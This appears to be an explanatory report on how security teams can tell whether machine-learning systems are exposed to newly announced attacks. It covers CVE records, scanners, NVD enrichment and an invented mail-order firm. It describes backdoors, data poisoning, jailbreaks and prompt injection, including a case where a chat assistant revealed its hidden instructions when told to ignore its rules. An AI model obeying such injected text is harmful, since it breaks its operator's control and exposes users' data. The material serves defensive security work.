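# Checking whether a machine-learning system is exposed to a newly announced attack

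## What does a security team need to know when a new attack is announced?

A machine-learning (ML) system is a trained model together with the software, data, hardware and services it needs to run. It learns part of its behaviour from examples, so an attacker has more targets than in ordinary software: the examples, the trained model and the model's inputs. A security team may learn of a new attack from a research paper, a supplier's notice, a press report or a public database. Its analysts mostly want to know whether their organisation is affected.

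When a new attack is announced, a security team needs to know whether it could succeed against their own system. For ordinary software, they can often find out by running a scanner that compares the installed programs with a public list of flaws. For ML systems the answer is often unclear, partly because people use the words "vulnerability" and "exposure" loosely. A vulnerability is a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a system's security policy. A deployed system is exposed to a particular attack if that attack could succeed against it, given how its owner has configured it and uses it. For example, a web server with a flawed feature has a vulnerability, but it isn't exposed if its owner has switched that feature off. An announcement usually describes a vulnerability, so the analyst still has to work out whether their own system is exposed.

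This question is coming up more often. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), citing IBM's 2026 breach report, reports that security incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches in one research cycle.

### Where the question comes from

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) give the best-known statement of the analyst's question in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study. They interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their ML systems. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and the rest ranged from banking to food processing.

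Few of the organisations were ready for an attack. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems and wanted guidance (the paper's introduction says 25 of 28). Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on ML, and six were willing to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that widely used ML toolkits had already withstood such attacks, as they would expect of ordinary software libraries from large companies.

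Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that an analyst who sees an attack in the news mostly wants to know "Is my organization affected by the attack?" They added that organisations at the time could not scan an ML environment for known ML-specific vulnerabilities. This was their own judgement, and no count from their interviews supports it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) repeated the point in its summary of their paper, stating that it was not clear how anyone could scan ML infrastructure after an alert.

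The study describes a narrow sample of organisations in 2020. It left out startups, leaned towards security-sensitive fields, and drew mostly on the United States and Europe. The interviewers showed each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, the corruption of training data. Nobody chose attacks on the ML supply chain or on software dependencies, which now make up a good part of the news, and the list did not include jailbreaks or prompt injection. The counts add up to 29, although 28 organisations made one choice each, so the smaller counts may be slightly off.

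Later studies point the same way, though they don't measure quite the same thing. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed five studies of practitioners from 2020 to 2022 and found that attitudes had barely changed. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Nearly none had tested a model against attacks before release, none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards, and most could not tell whether their systems were vulnerable. The researchers recruited these developers on a freelancing platform, so the result shows little about what a dedicated security team could find out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

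### How the ordinary method works

The method that Siva Kumar and colleagues found missing for ML is routine for conventional software. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the product's maker. The maker or another authorised body gives the flaw a number and publishes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry for that vulnerability. Each company keeps an inventory of what it has installed, part of which can come from software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the software components inside a product. In a step called version matching, a scanner compares the inventory with the CVE records and reports every match. A person then confirms the finding and installs the corrected version or applies a workaround.

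The check depends on what the vulnerability's CVE record contains. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to identify at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier's name, the product's name, versions and dates. The record must also mark at least one product as "affected" or "unknown". Whoever assigns the CVE number must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes the programme's main purpose as identifying each vulnerability and linking it to specific versions of code.

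A flaw in the Apache HTTP Server, a widely used web server, shows the method at its best. *CVE-2026-23918* (Covener, 2026), published on 4 May 2026, announced a "double free", in which the server released the same block of memory twice after receiving a certain sequence of HTTP/2 traffic. (HTTP/2 is a newer version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages.) The error could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The announcement listed one affected version, 2.4.66, and one corrected version, 2.4.67. If a company runs 2.4.65 on one machine and 2.4.66 on another, a scanner can pick out the second machine from its version number alone.

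The same example also shows that a scan with no matches means only that nobody has yet published a matching flaw. According to Apache's list of fixed flaws, the security team received the report on 10 December 2025 and the developers corrected the source code a day later, but Apache did not release the corrected version until May 2026. For almost five months, a scanner that relied on public records had nothing to match. In November 2026 Apache disclosed a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-119618, in every version from 2.4.55 to 2.4.70. That range includes 2.4.67, the version that administrators had installed in May to be safe.

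*An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a systematic review, lists high rates of false alarms and late or incomplete information about flaws among the reasons practitioners hesitate to act on a scanner's results, even for conventional software. Scanning ML systems involves the same problems and additional ones.

### Four questions inside one

To find out whether a new attack affects its system, a security team needs to answer four questions: is the targeted component present, is it an affected version, can an attacker reach it, and does the attack work in this deployment? The team can answer the first two by matching versions, but the other two usually require someone who knows the deployment.

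To check whether affected software is present, a security team needs to know the names under which it is distributed. The Apache module that handles HTTP/2 comes with the web server, but its developers also publish it separately on GitHub with its own version numbers. For the November flaw, Apache therefore gives two ranges of affected versions, one for the server and another, 2.0.8 to 2.0.42, for the separate module. An inventory that records only the server's version can miss a machine on which someone has installed the module by hand.

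Reachability is whether an attacker's input can get to the vulnerable code in a given deployment. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-23918* (2026), includes a workaround from the software company Red Hat, which is to disable the HTTP/2 module. A server with the module off still runs version 2.4.66, so a simple scanner will report it, but the attacker's traffic can no longer reach the faulty code. A server that only trusted machines on an internal network can contact is less exposed than a public one, because an attacker would first have to get into that network.

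Whether the attack works also depends on the rest of the system's set-up. Security Boulevard (2026), in an article that also advertises a protective product, reports that the May flaw affects Apache only in its multi-threaded modes (worker and event), not in the older prefork mode. Apache's short announcement does not include that distinction, so an administrator would want to confirm it before relying on it. Sometimes the maker does state the conditions. CVE-2026-63292, also in Apache, covers every version from 2.4.0 to 2.4.68, but the attack needs a particular way of mapping host names to folders and a size limit that the administrator has raised above its default. Almost every server that had missed the update would be running an affected version, but probably few had both settings.

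A team can also test the point directly with a proof of concept, which is working code or input that demonstrates an attack.

A system is exposed only if the answer to all four questions is yes, so one firm no closes the case. The team can answer them in any order. If it can easily establish that no outsider can reach a component, the component's version matters less for today's decision. An "unknown" leaves the case open unless another question yields a no, and checks on ML systems leave many unknowns.

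### What an ML system consists of, and what can go wrong in it

In its guide to attacks on ML, the US standards institute NIST (2025) includes among the components of an AI system the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the wider software that contains it. The model is mostly its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how, at run time, an input goes through preprocessing, then the model, and often further steps before the system acts on the result. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, some network intrusion detection systems send traffic with a known signature down a separate path that uses no ML. This matters a good deal for reachability, because an attack that succeeds against a bare model in a laboratory may have to get through several other components first.

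Many companies use models that others trained, at least in part. A base model is one that others build on, and a derived model is made from one by further training, merging, compression or distillation (training a new model to imitate an existing one). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. A hosted model is run by another company, and customers can only send it queries.

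Announcements of new attacks fall into three kinds, according to where the trouble lies.

Some newly announced attacks exploit a flaw in the surrounding software, such as the library that loads a model's file or the server that passes queries to the model. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms under AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. The ordinary method applies to these attacks, at least in principle, because the flaw is in code that has versions, and someone can publish a record naming the affected versions.

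Others concern a malicious or tainted file or dataset. In March 2026, according to *Governing at Machine Speed*, attackers inserted malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that relays requests to AI models and is present in roughly 36% of cloud environments. They published both versions through PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and collected login credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed. A list of installed packages still helps here, because the security team can check it for the affected version numbers. A tainted dataset is harder to deal with, because a company may have trained a model on it years ago, and deleting it now doesn't change the resulting weights. The model may then have a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST's example is an image model that gives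 the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a square of white pixels.

The remaining announcements concern a weakness in what the model has learned, rather than a faulty line of code or a planted file. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output, such as a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's or operator's wishes. NIST's definition of prompt injection also covers instructions that the user types in directly.

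All four questions are harder to answer precisely when the weakness is learned. To tell whether the flaw is present, a team needs to know which model is in use and which models it was derived from. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) should provide this by adding models, datasets and their origins to the software list. The affected "version" may be a set of weights that the company has since trained further. An attacker reaches the flaw by getting text or an image to the model, which anyone can do with a public chatbot. Whether the attack works is usually a matter of degree. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, for the model they tested. The same attack's success against a different model is called transfer, and it may be high, low or unknown.

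### An invented company

An invented company, Ostrey, will illustrate these distinctions. It sells garden tools by mail order and has a small security team, a scanner for ordinary software, and three ML systems.

| System | Where the model comes from | Where it runs | What Ostrey can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant, which answers customers' questions | An open-weight language model that Ostrey fine-tuned (trained further) on its own past conversations | Ostrey's servers | Weights, serving software, its own training data |
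| Image classifier, which sorts photos of returned goods into damaged and undamaged | Ostrey trained it in-house | Ostrey's servers | Weights, software, and the training photos if it kept them |
| Writing tool, which staff use to draft product descriptions | A hosted model from another company | The supplier's servers | Its own queries, the replies, and what the supplier publishes |

Suppose the announcement describes a flaw in the program that serves the support assistant's model. Ostrey's team can proceed much as with the web server, by finding the program, reading its version, and checking whether customers' requests pass through the faulty part. The supplier of the hosted model may run the same program, but Ostrey cannot check whether it does.

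If attackers have instead planted doctored pictures in a public photo collection, the team needs to know whether its classifier was trained on them. The engineer who trained it used some public photos and has since left. A scan of the server will show which software is installed, but not which pictures were used in training. The team has to find old download records, ask former colleagues, or look for signs of the planted behaviour in the classifier.

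Suppose a research group publishes a jailbreak that succeeds in 60% of attempts against the base model Ostrey used to build its assistant. Ostrey's classifier isn't exposed, because it doesn't read text. The assistant might be, but its weights differ from the tested model's, and Ostrey has put a filter in front of it. The 60% figure is therefore a reason to investigate the assistant, but it doesn't estimate the risk to Ostrey's own system.

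Only employees use the writing tool, but text from outsiders can still reach the hosted model through it. If an employee pastes in a supplier's email and asks for a summary, the supplier's text goes to the model, so an announcement about prompt injection concerns Ostrey.

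## Do flaws in models get public records that a scanner can use?

After reading about the jailbreak against its assistant's base model, Ostrey's team might start by running its scanner, which would probably find nothing. A scanner can find only flaws that someone has recorded in a form it can read. Memory errors in software libraries usually have such records. For example, a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used ML library, has a CVE record. Weaknesses in what a model has learned are much less likely to have one, and security specialists disagree about whether they should.

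### One flaw shared by almost every classifier

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) use a thought experiment to examine what would happen if flaws in ML received CVE numbers. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities and can assign CVE numbers.

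Their example was a note that CERT/CC had already published under its own number, VU#425163, without a CVE number. It concerns classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft inputs that make such a classifier give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen. Nearly all modern neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent.

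Organisations often use a severity score to decide which flaws to fix first. The usual one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions about the flaw, assuming a "reasonable worst case". Spring and colleagues answered them for VU#425163 as follows.

| CVSS question | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Some systems accept inputs from a distance |
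| How complex is the attack? | Low | Attackers can automate it |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | Some systems accept inputs without a login |
| Must a user do something? | No | The classifier processes the input by itself |
| Can the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | A wrong answer can change what a car or robot does |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | The researchers left this out of the case |
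| Loss of integrity | High | The classifier's output is wrong |
| Loss of availability | High | A misled car could crash |

The score is 10.0, the maximum. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the first four answers give an exploitability value of about 3.9 and the other four an impact value of about 5.8. The formula adds these, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the harm can spread, and caps the result of about 10.4 at 10.

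Two of the answers depend on the car. If the classifier only sorts photos, as Ostrey's does, the harm stays inside the component and nothing crashes, and the same formula gives 7.5. The score therefore reflects the worst use anyone can think of, and people use gradient descent for almost everything. Spring and colleagues doubted that 10.0 was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was the problem. If every flaw of this kind scored 10.0, an analyst couldn't use the score to decide which to deal with first.

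The flaw in the note also has no vendor. The CVE rules give a product's owner a large say in whether a report describes a vulnerability. For a shared method, a standards body can fill that role, as one does for MD5, an old way of computing a file's fingerprint that has its own CVE record. No such body looks after gradient descent. The people who published the basic way of training neural networks with it in the late 1980s come closest to being its vendor, but they are hardly responsible for maintaining it.

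Under the rules, the number of records the flaw would receive depends on whether there is a safe way to use the shared method. Floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle fractions, has known errors, but programmers know how to avoid them, so each product that handles them badly gets its own record. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules call for a single record covering every affected product. That record would correctly apply to Ostrey's image classifier, but also to almost every other classifier in use, so it would not help a team decide which of its systems needed attention.

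The researchers did not expect a simple scan to find affected systems either. Nobody keeps a list of which products use which algorithms, and companies that sell proprietary products rarely reveal theirs. At least in the medium term, staff would have to find vulnerable systems mostly by hand, by adding notes to the organisation's inventory. They thought there was a real possibility that the flaw would have a CVE number but nobody would ever identify it on a deployed system.

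They concluded from the wording of the rules that VU#425163 qualified for a CVE number. Several analysts at CERT/CC still opposed assigning one. They pointed out that nobody owns the algorithm and that some models never receive input from an attacker. They also worried that many organisations have policies requiring them to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, when the only known remedy was to surround the model with other defences. The paper makes no final recommendation.

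### Giving the number to a model instead

Spring and colleagues then tried assigning the number to a particular trained model. This suits a scanner better, because a published model has a version and may stay in use for years. Their example was another research group's T-shirt, printed with a pattern that hid the wearer from two systems that detect people in images, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Spring and colleagues called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

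CVE-tee describes one trick against named models, so its advice could be more specific than the advice for VU#425163, which could only be general. A site could enforce a dress code or switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern that shows up as heat is harder to make than a printed shirt.

Giving models public records is difficult because models have many copies and descendants. Programmers had rebuilt Faster R-CNN in several ML frameworks, and others had trained their own versions on the same pictures. Someone would have to decide which of these counted as the same product. According to the researchers, every released model would also have at least one unresolved record, because in every case they knew of, an attacker who knew a model's defences could get past them. They still estimated no more than several hundred new records a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers assigned in 2019.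 They also worried that some researchers would think a CVE number reflected badly on their work and stop sharing their models.

CVE-2019-8760 may already be a record much like this. It concerns Face ID, Apple's face recognition for unlocking phones, and Apple fixed the flaw by improving the models behind it. Apple owns those models, distributes them as part of its own software and can replace them, so a version check is enough to find phones that need the update. Few derived models have an owner who controls their distribution and replacement in this way.

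### Where should the record go?

The main argument for keeping records of model flaws is that each flaw needs a common name. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like identifiers. An identifier lets researchers, suppliers and users be sure they are discussing the same flaw, even when no scanner can use the identifier.

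Several of the CERT/CC analysts hold a second view, that these flaws belong in a list of types of weakness. The best-known list is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes general mistakes such as buffer overflows. In 2020 Spring and colleagues found a single CWE entry on attacks against ML, CWE-1039, which covers adversarial examples. The list now also has an entry for prompt injection. According to *CWE 1427*, a copy of that entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, designers may introduce this weakness when their application does not distinguish trusted from untrusted input. Cisco reports that a CWE working group now reviews AI-related submissions. These entries help people design safer systems, but they do not name affected products or versions for a scanner to match.

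The third view is that records should be assigned to the software around the model. NVIDIA, which publishes both models and the software that runs them, argues for this in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* by comparing a model to a database. In a "blind SQL injection", an attacker uses carefully built queries to extract a database's contents a little at a time. The database is working as designed, and the fault is in the application that let the queries through. NVIDIA argues that a model answering a hostile prompt is likewise only doing inference, so any CVE should go to the application that failed to control access or filter the input.

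NVIDIA proposes two tests for a record on a model. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, because any model that anyone can query freely is open to the same families of attack. A possible exception is weights that someone has deliberately poisoned during training to plant a backdoor. People can identify and track such a file as a distinct object, although NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks will often handle it better.

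The comparison with databases is weaker than it looks. Programmers know how to query a database safely, so an unsafe query is a mistake in the application, but nobody has a comparably reliable method for handling adversarial examples or prompt injection. As in Spring and colleagues' floating-point example, this matters because the CVE rules call for one shared record for a component if there is no safe way to use it.

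NVIDIA's second test also seems to treat models as more alike than they are. A particular jailbreak may succeed in 60% of attempts on one model and almost never on another. Users of the first model could act on a record naming it, for example by changing models. NVIDIA's argument is stronger for the general weakness in VU#425163, where users would learn from a record only that models have a well-known problem.

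Practice has moved towards NVIDIA's position. In October 2025 a working group on AI told the CVE Program's board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, according to its minutes (CVE Board, 2025). CIRCL lists 29 CVE records under the prompt injection entry. The newest, from November 2026, covers versions up to 1.0.0 of OpsTree REMS, an application with a built-in chat assistant. A logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its rules.

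A scanner can use that record because it names an application and a version range. A company that has built a different assistant on the same model gets no warning from it, even if the same trick works on that assistant. The figure of 29 is probably too low, because the CVE rules recommend CWE categories but don't require them, and a publisher may file a prompt injection under a broader category.

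### How the current rules treat jailbreaks and prompt injection

The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, don't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. They forbid numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE numbers, from basing a decision solely on a product's use of AI or ML, so these authorities have to apply the general rules.

Under those rules, a vulnerability must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or breaking a security policy. A prompt injection that lets a stranger read another customer's messages clearly qualifies, but a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write offensive text for the user who requested it may not. That depends partly on whether the supplier has presented the model's refusals as a security feature or only as a way to control content.

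Another rule, which the programme clarified in the August version, probably excludes many jailbreaks. Under this rule, getting around an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or blocking attacks should not normally count as a vulnerability. A filter for harmful requests is one such method, and training a model to refuse them could be another. But the rule makes an exception for methods that are fundamentally ineffective, and under a separate rule, authorities should assign a number if they still can't decide after a good-faith effort. So two careful authorities could easily reach opposite decisions about the same jailbreak.

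The supplier's opinion strongly influences whether a flaw gets a number. If the supplier is a numbering authority, it usually gets the first chance to assign a number to a flaw in its own product. If it calls something a vulnerability, others should agree. OpenAI is a numbering authority and covers flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its distributed software or its data (OpenAI, 2025). A jailbreak that only changes the text a user sees does not obviously fit that description.

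Numbering authorities may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has altered it to include a backdoor. A poisoned model could therefore get a record, which is consistent with NVIDIA's exception.

Models that have never left the company that trained them normally get no record, because the rules advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. Ostrey's image classifier is one such model. Even if a researcher proved that it had a backdoor, a scanner would have no public entry to compare it with.

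The AI working group, which Zafran says began in August 2024, has been trying to make these decisions more predictable. By October 2025 it had a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, covering prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The board asked for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, much the same problem that divided the analysts at CERT/CC.

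### What suppliers will accept as a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the supplier first. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied whether suppliers would accept such reports. They took 264 companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering nine AI-related categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the main platforms for bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and through search engines. They found 168 policies and categorized their contents.

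They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). The share without one was lowest among model providers, at 8%, and highest among companies selling data science and ML platforms, at 68%. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
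| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The 27% for jailbreaks is three of the 11 policies that mentioned them. Most of the 264 did not mention jailbreaks. One company changing its policy would move the percentage by nine points, but the difference between jailbreaks and the other attacks is fairly large.

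Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight objected that the reporter could not show enough impact, and seven described the behaviour as expected. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Five reported trouble reproducing the result, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch it directly. These are sensible reasons for not paying a bounty, but a jailbreak may harm someone other than the user who types it. If Ostrey's assistant writes something false or dangerous for a customer, Ostrey has a problem even if the supplier of the base model does not count the flaw as a vulnerability.

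The study covers companies, so it doesn't show how individuals who publish derived models handle reports. The policies in it date from August 2025 or earlier, and suppliers were changing them quickly. Accepting a report doesn't commit a company to publishing a CVE record, and some companies fix the problem and tell only their customers.

### Catalogues made for AI flaws

Zafran describes two catalogues built specifically for AI. MITRE ATLAS, from the non-profit that also runs the CVE Program, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development.

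A technique in ATLAS describes a way of attacking, such as corrupting training data, that may apply to thousands of systems, so it has no list of affected versions. Ostrey's team could use the catalogue to understand an announcement and decide which of its three systems to check first, but not to determine whether any of them is exposed. AVID's classification helps people describe failures consistently, but matching versions would also require each entry to give the model's developer, exact name and version in a standard form, and Ostrey's inventory to record the same details.

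Even a well-kept catalogue entry for one model might leave out others with the same weakness. Piao and colleagues cite calls for standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for the people who find them, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. With a relay, a researcher who broke a base model would not have to contact every company that had built a product on it. Someone would still need to know which companies those were, and there is no general list. Spring and colleagues had the same problem when they asked whom CERT/CC would notify about VU#425163.

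### The change at the National Vulnerability Database

Flaws in the software around a model usually have a CVE record, but a scanner still has to match the product named in the record to the one installed. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to aim to help by "enriching" every record. Its *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that this means adding a severity score, a CWE category and a statement of the affected products. The statement uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard, machine-readable way of naming products, and can specify a range of versions and a condition, such as a particular operating system. A scanner can compare it directly with an inventory that uses the same names.

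On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its staff enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not keep up.

NIST now gives priority to records of flaws that the US government lists as known to have been exploited, flaws in software used within the federal government, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. All other records still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into an unscheduled category. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, which it will do as its resources allow.

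Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reproduces the list of critical software, which includes operating systems, web browsers, network tools and backup systems but has no separate category for software that runs models. A flaw in an ML library or a program that serves models could still get priority if a federal agency uses the software or attackers have already exploited the flaw. A less common tool that a company like Ostrey has chosen may meet neither condition.

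If someone publishes a flaw in the program that serves Ostrey's assistant and NIST does not enrich the record, the record will still name the product, but the name may not match the one in Ostrey's inventory. The publisher might use the project's name, while the inventory uses the name of the package that Ostrey's engineer installed. A scanner that relies on CPE names from the NVD may then report nothing, which looks to the analyst like a clean result. A scanner that matches names more loosely is less likely to miss the flaw but will raise more false alarms.

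The effect varies between products because scanner companies can use other sources. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* calls the change bad news for organisations that depend mainly on the NVD for severity measures, and a drawback for those whose scanning relies on its CPE data. Tenable sells a scanner and has an interest in saying so, but its account agrees with NIST's description of what the CPE statements are for.

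Matching products to records was already difficult. According to the CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that one piece of open-source code can end up in many products, under inconsistent names and with incomplete identifiers. Poor data causes false alarms that staff have to check by hand, and leaves customers unable to tell whether they are affected. Olandt recommended package URLs (PURLs), short identifiers that give a package's source and its name there. If a supplier lists these in its SBOM, a tool can search for the original package directly.

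PURLs would help Ostrey much more with the program that serves its assistant than with the assistant's weights, which Ostrey has changed by further training. Even a perfect identifier for the base model would show only where the weights came from, and a scanner would still need a record of the flaw to match against that identifier.

### More records, and a pilot for AI companies

The CVE Program had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). By 18 November the total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). O'Flaherty attributes much of the growth in the number of records to researchers who use AI to find flaws. In August NIST asked for public comments on modernising the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA, the US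 cybersecurity agency that sponsors the CVE Program, has also proposed changes to make the records more accurate.

CISA also wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reported in the spring. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes how leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other organisations' products. The pilot is due to run for six months and then have a formal review.

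The companies would have to supply evidence others can reproduce, have a person check each finding, and identify the product by its code repository or download page. They would also have to give affected versions in the form easiest for users to process, such as a range of releases. If the product's supplier is a numbering authority, the AI company must leave the assignment to the supplier. For other suppliers, it can publish a record after 72 hours if nobody else has done so.

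Some of the pilot's requirements concern exposure as well as version matching. Companies should use their models to assess whether an attack is likely to matter in real configurations, and should not assign a number if the only vulnerable set-up is one the supplier does not support. The programme also recommends recording the settings and access an attack needs. A team could often use that record to tell whether the flaw is reachable in its own system without investigating it from scratch.

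The pilot covers flaws that AI finds in products and adds no procedure for weaknesses that a model has learned. If the pilot works as intended, Ostrey will have better records for its web server and for the program that serves its assistant. Whether a jailbreak against the assistant's base model gets a record will still depend on the general CVE rules and on whether the model's developer regards it as a vulnerability.

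## Why can a scanner miss a known flaw in the software that runs a model?

A scanner can miss a known flaw in the program that serves a model if its inventory of installed software is inaccurate. These flaws should be the easiest kind for a security team to check because they usually have CVE records, but the software around ML models is hard to inventory. Staff can install much of it in minutes, and a package often contains third-party code that its list of components leaves out.

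### Finding the machines that run models

Before Ostrey's team can match any versions, it needs to know which machines run models. A network scan finds some of them by trying to connect to the company's addresses and recording which programs reply. The cloud provider's console shows the servers the company rents. If engineers use containers, which package a program with the files it needs, the platform that manages the containers can list them.

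A network scan can't detect a program that accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A list of rented servers shows their size and cost, but often not what engineers have installed on them. Neither method covers a developer's laptop on a home network.

A network scan can miss Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, because by default it replies only to other programs on the same machine. Changing one setting opens it to the network, but with the default setting, an Ostrey developer could use it for months without a scan detecting it. The team would need management software on the laptop that lists installed programs and running processes to find it.

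Many people have changed that setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint study with Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. Over 293 days, their scans recorded 175,108 different publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries (The Hacker News, January 2026).

Far fewer were online at any one time. About 36% of the hosts appeared in only one observation, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (September 2025) reports 10,600 public hosts. About 1,500 of them replied to at least one of two harmless questions about their purpose and instructions. Both studies counted servers that strangers could reach, and a server can be reachable without having a known flaw.

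A company scanning for its own servers can miss some of them. More than a quarter of the Ollama instances that Censys found were not on the program's default port (the numbered channel on which it listens), so a scan that tries only that port would miss them. A monthly scan could miss a server that an engineer switches on for an afternoon. In the SentinelLABS study, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. A company that scans only its own addresses would not check those networks.

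AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as running commands, make the search harder because employees can install them without asking anyone. The same is true of tool servers, which give agents access to something like a database or a calendar. The security company Expel advises companies to count the machines that run OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant that links models to messaging services such as Slack and WhatsApp. OpenClaw can execute commands and open files, and Expel tracks about 100 CVE records for it.

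A scanner may have no check for a program's flaws, even when the team has found the program. Expel looked at whether three scanner vendors, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, had published checks for the flaws most likely to attract attackers in ten AI tools. It reports coverage of 100% for Ollama, 44% for Anthropic's Claude tools and 22% for software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Each percentage covers only three flaws across the three vendors, so 44% seems to mean four of nine possible checks. Expel also counted only one group of Tenable's checks, and Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers, so the true coverage may be higher. The figures give a team reason to look up a particular CVE number in its own scanner, but they are too limited to rank scanners.

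### Libraries inside Python packages

Most ML software is partly written in Python, and engineers usually install it with pip, Python's standard installer. Pip normally downloads a "wheel", a ready-built package that can contain compiled libraries written in other languages. Bundling a library this way lets the package run on many versions of Linux. But the operating system's updates don't touch the bundled copy, so the package's publisher has to replace it whenever someone finds a flaw in the library.

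Scanners often overlook copies of libraries bundled inside other packages. Python's developers give the example of Pillow, a common image-handling package whose wheel contains 16 bundled libraries. Syft, a tool that generates SBOMs, and Grype, a scanner that works from them, detect none of the 16.

*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. Only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages bundled such libraries themselves, but the practice affected 28% of packages because others depend on those 1,878.

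The package scppin, for example, depends on igraph, which contains a copy of the XML library libxml2. That library had a known flaw, CVE-2025-6021. The copy came from a Red Hat system, even if the user installs scppin on a different version of Linux. To find out whether scppin is affected, an analyst has to know exactly which Red Hat build the copy came from.

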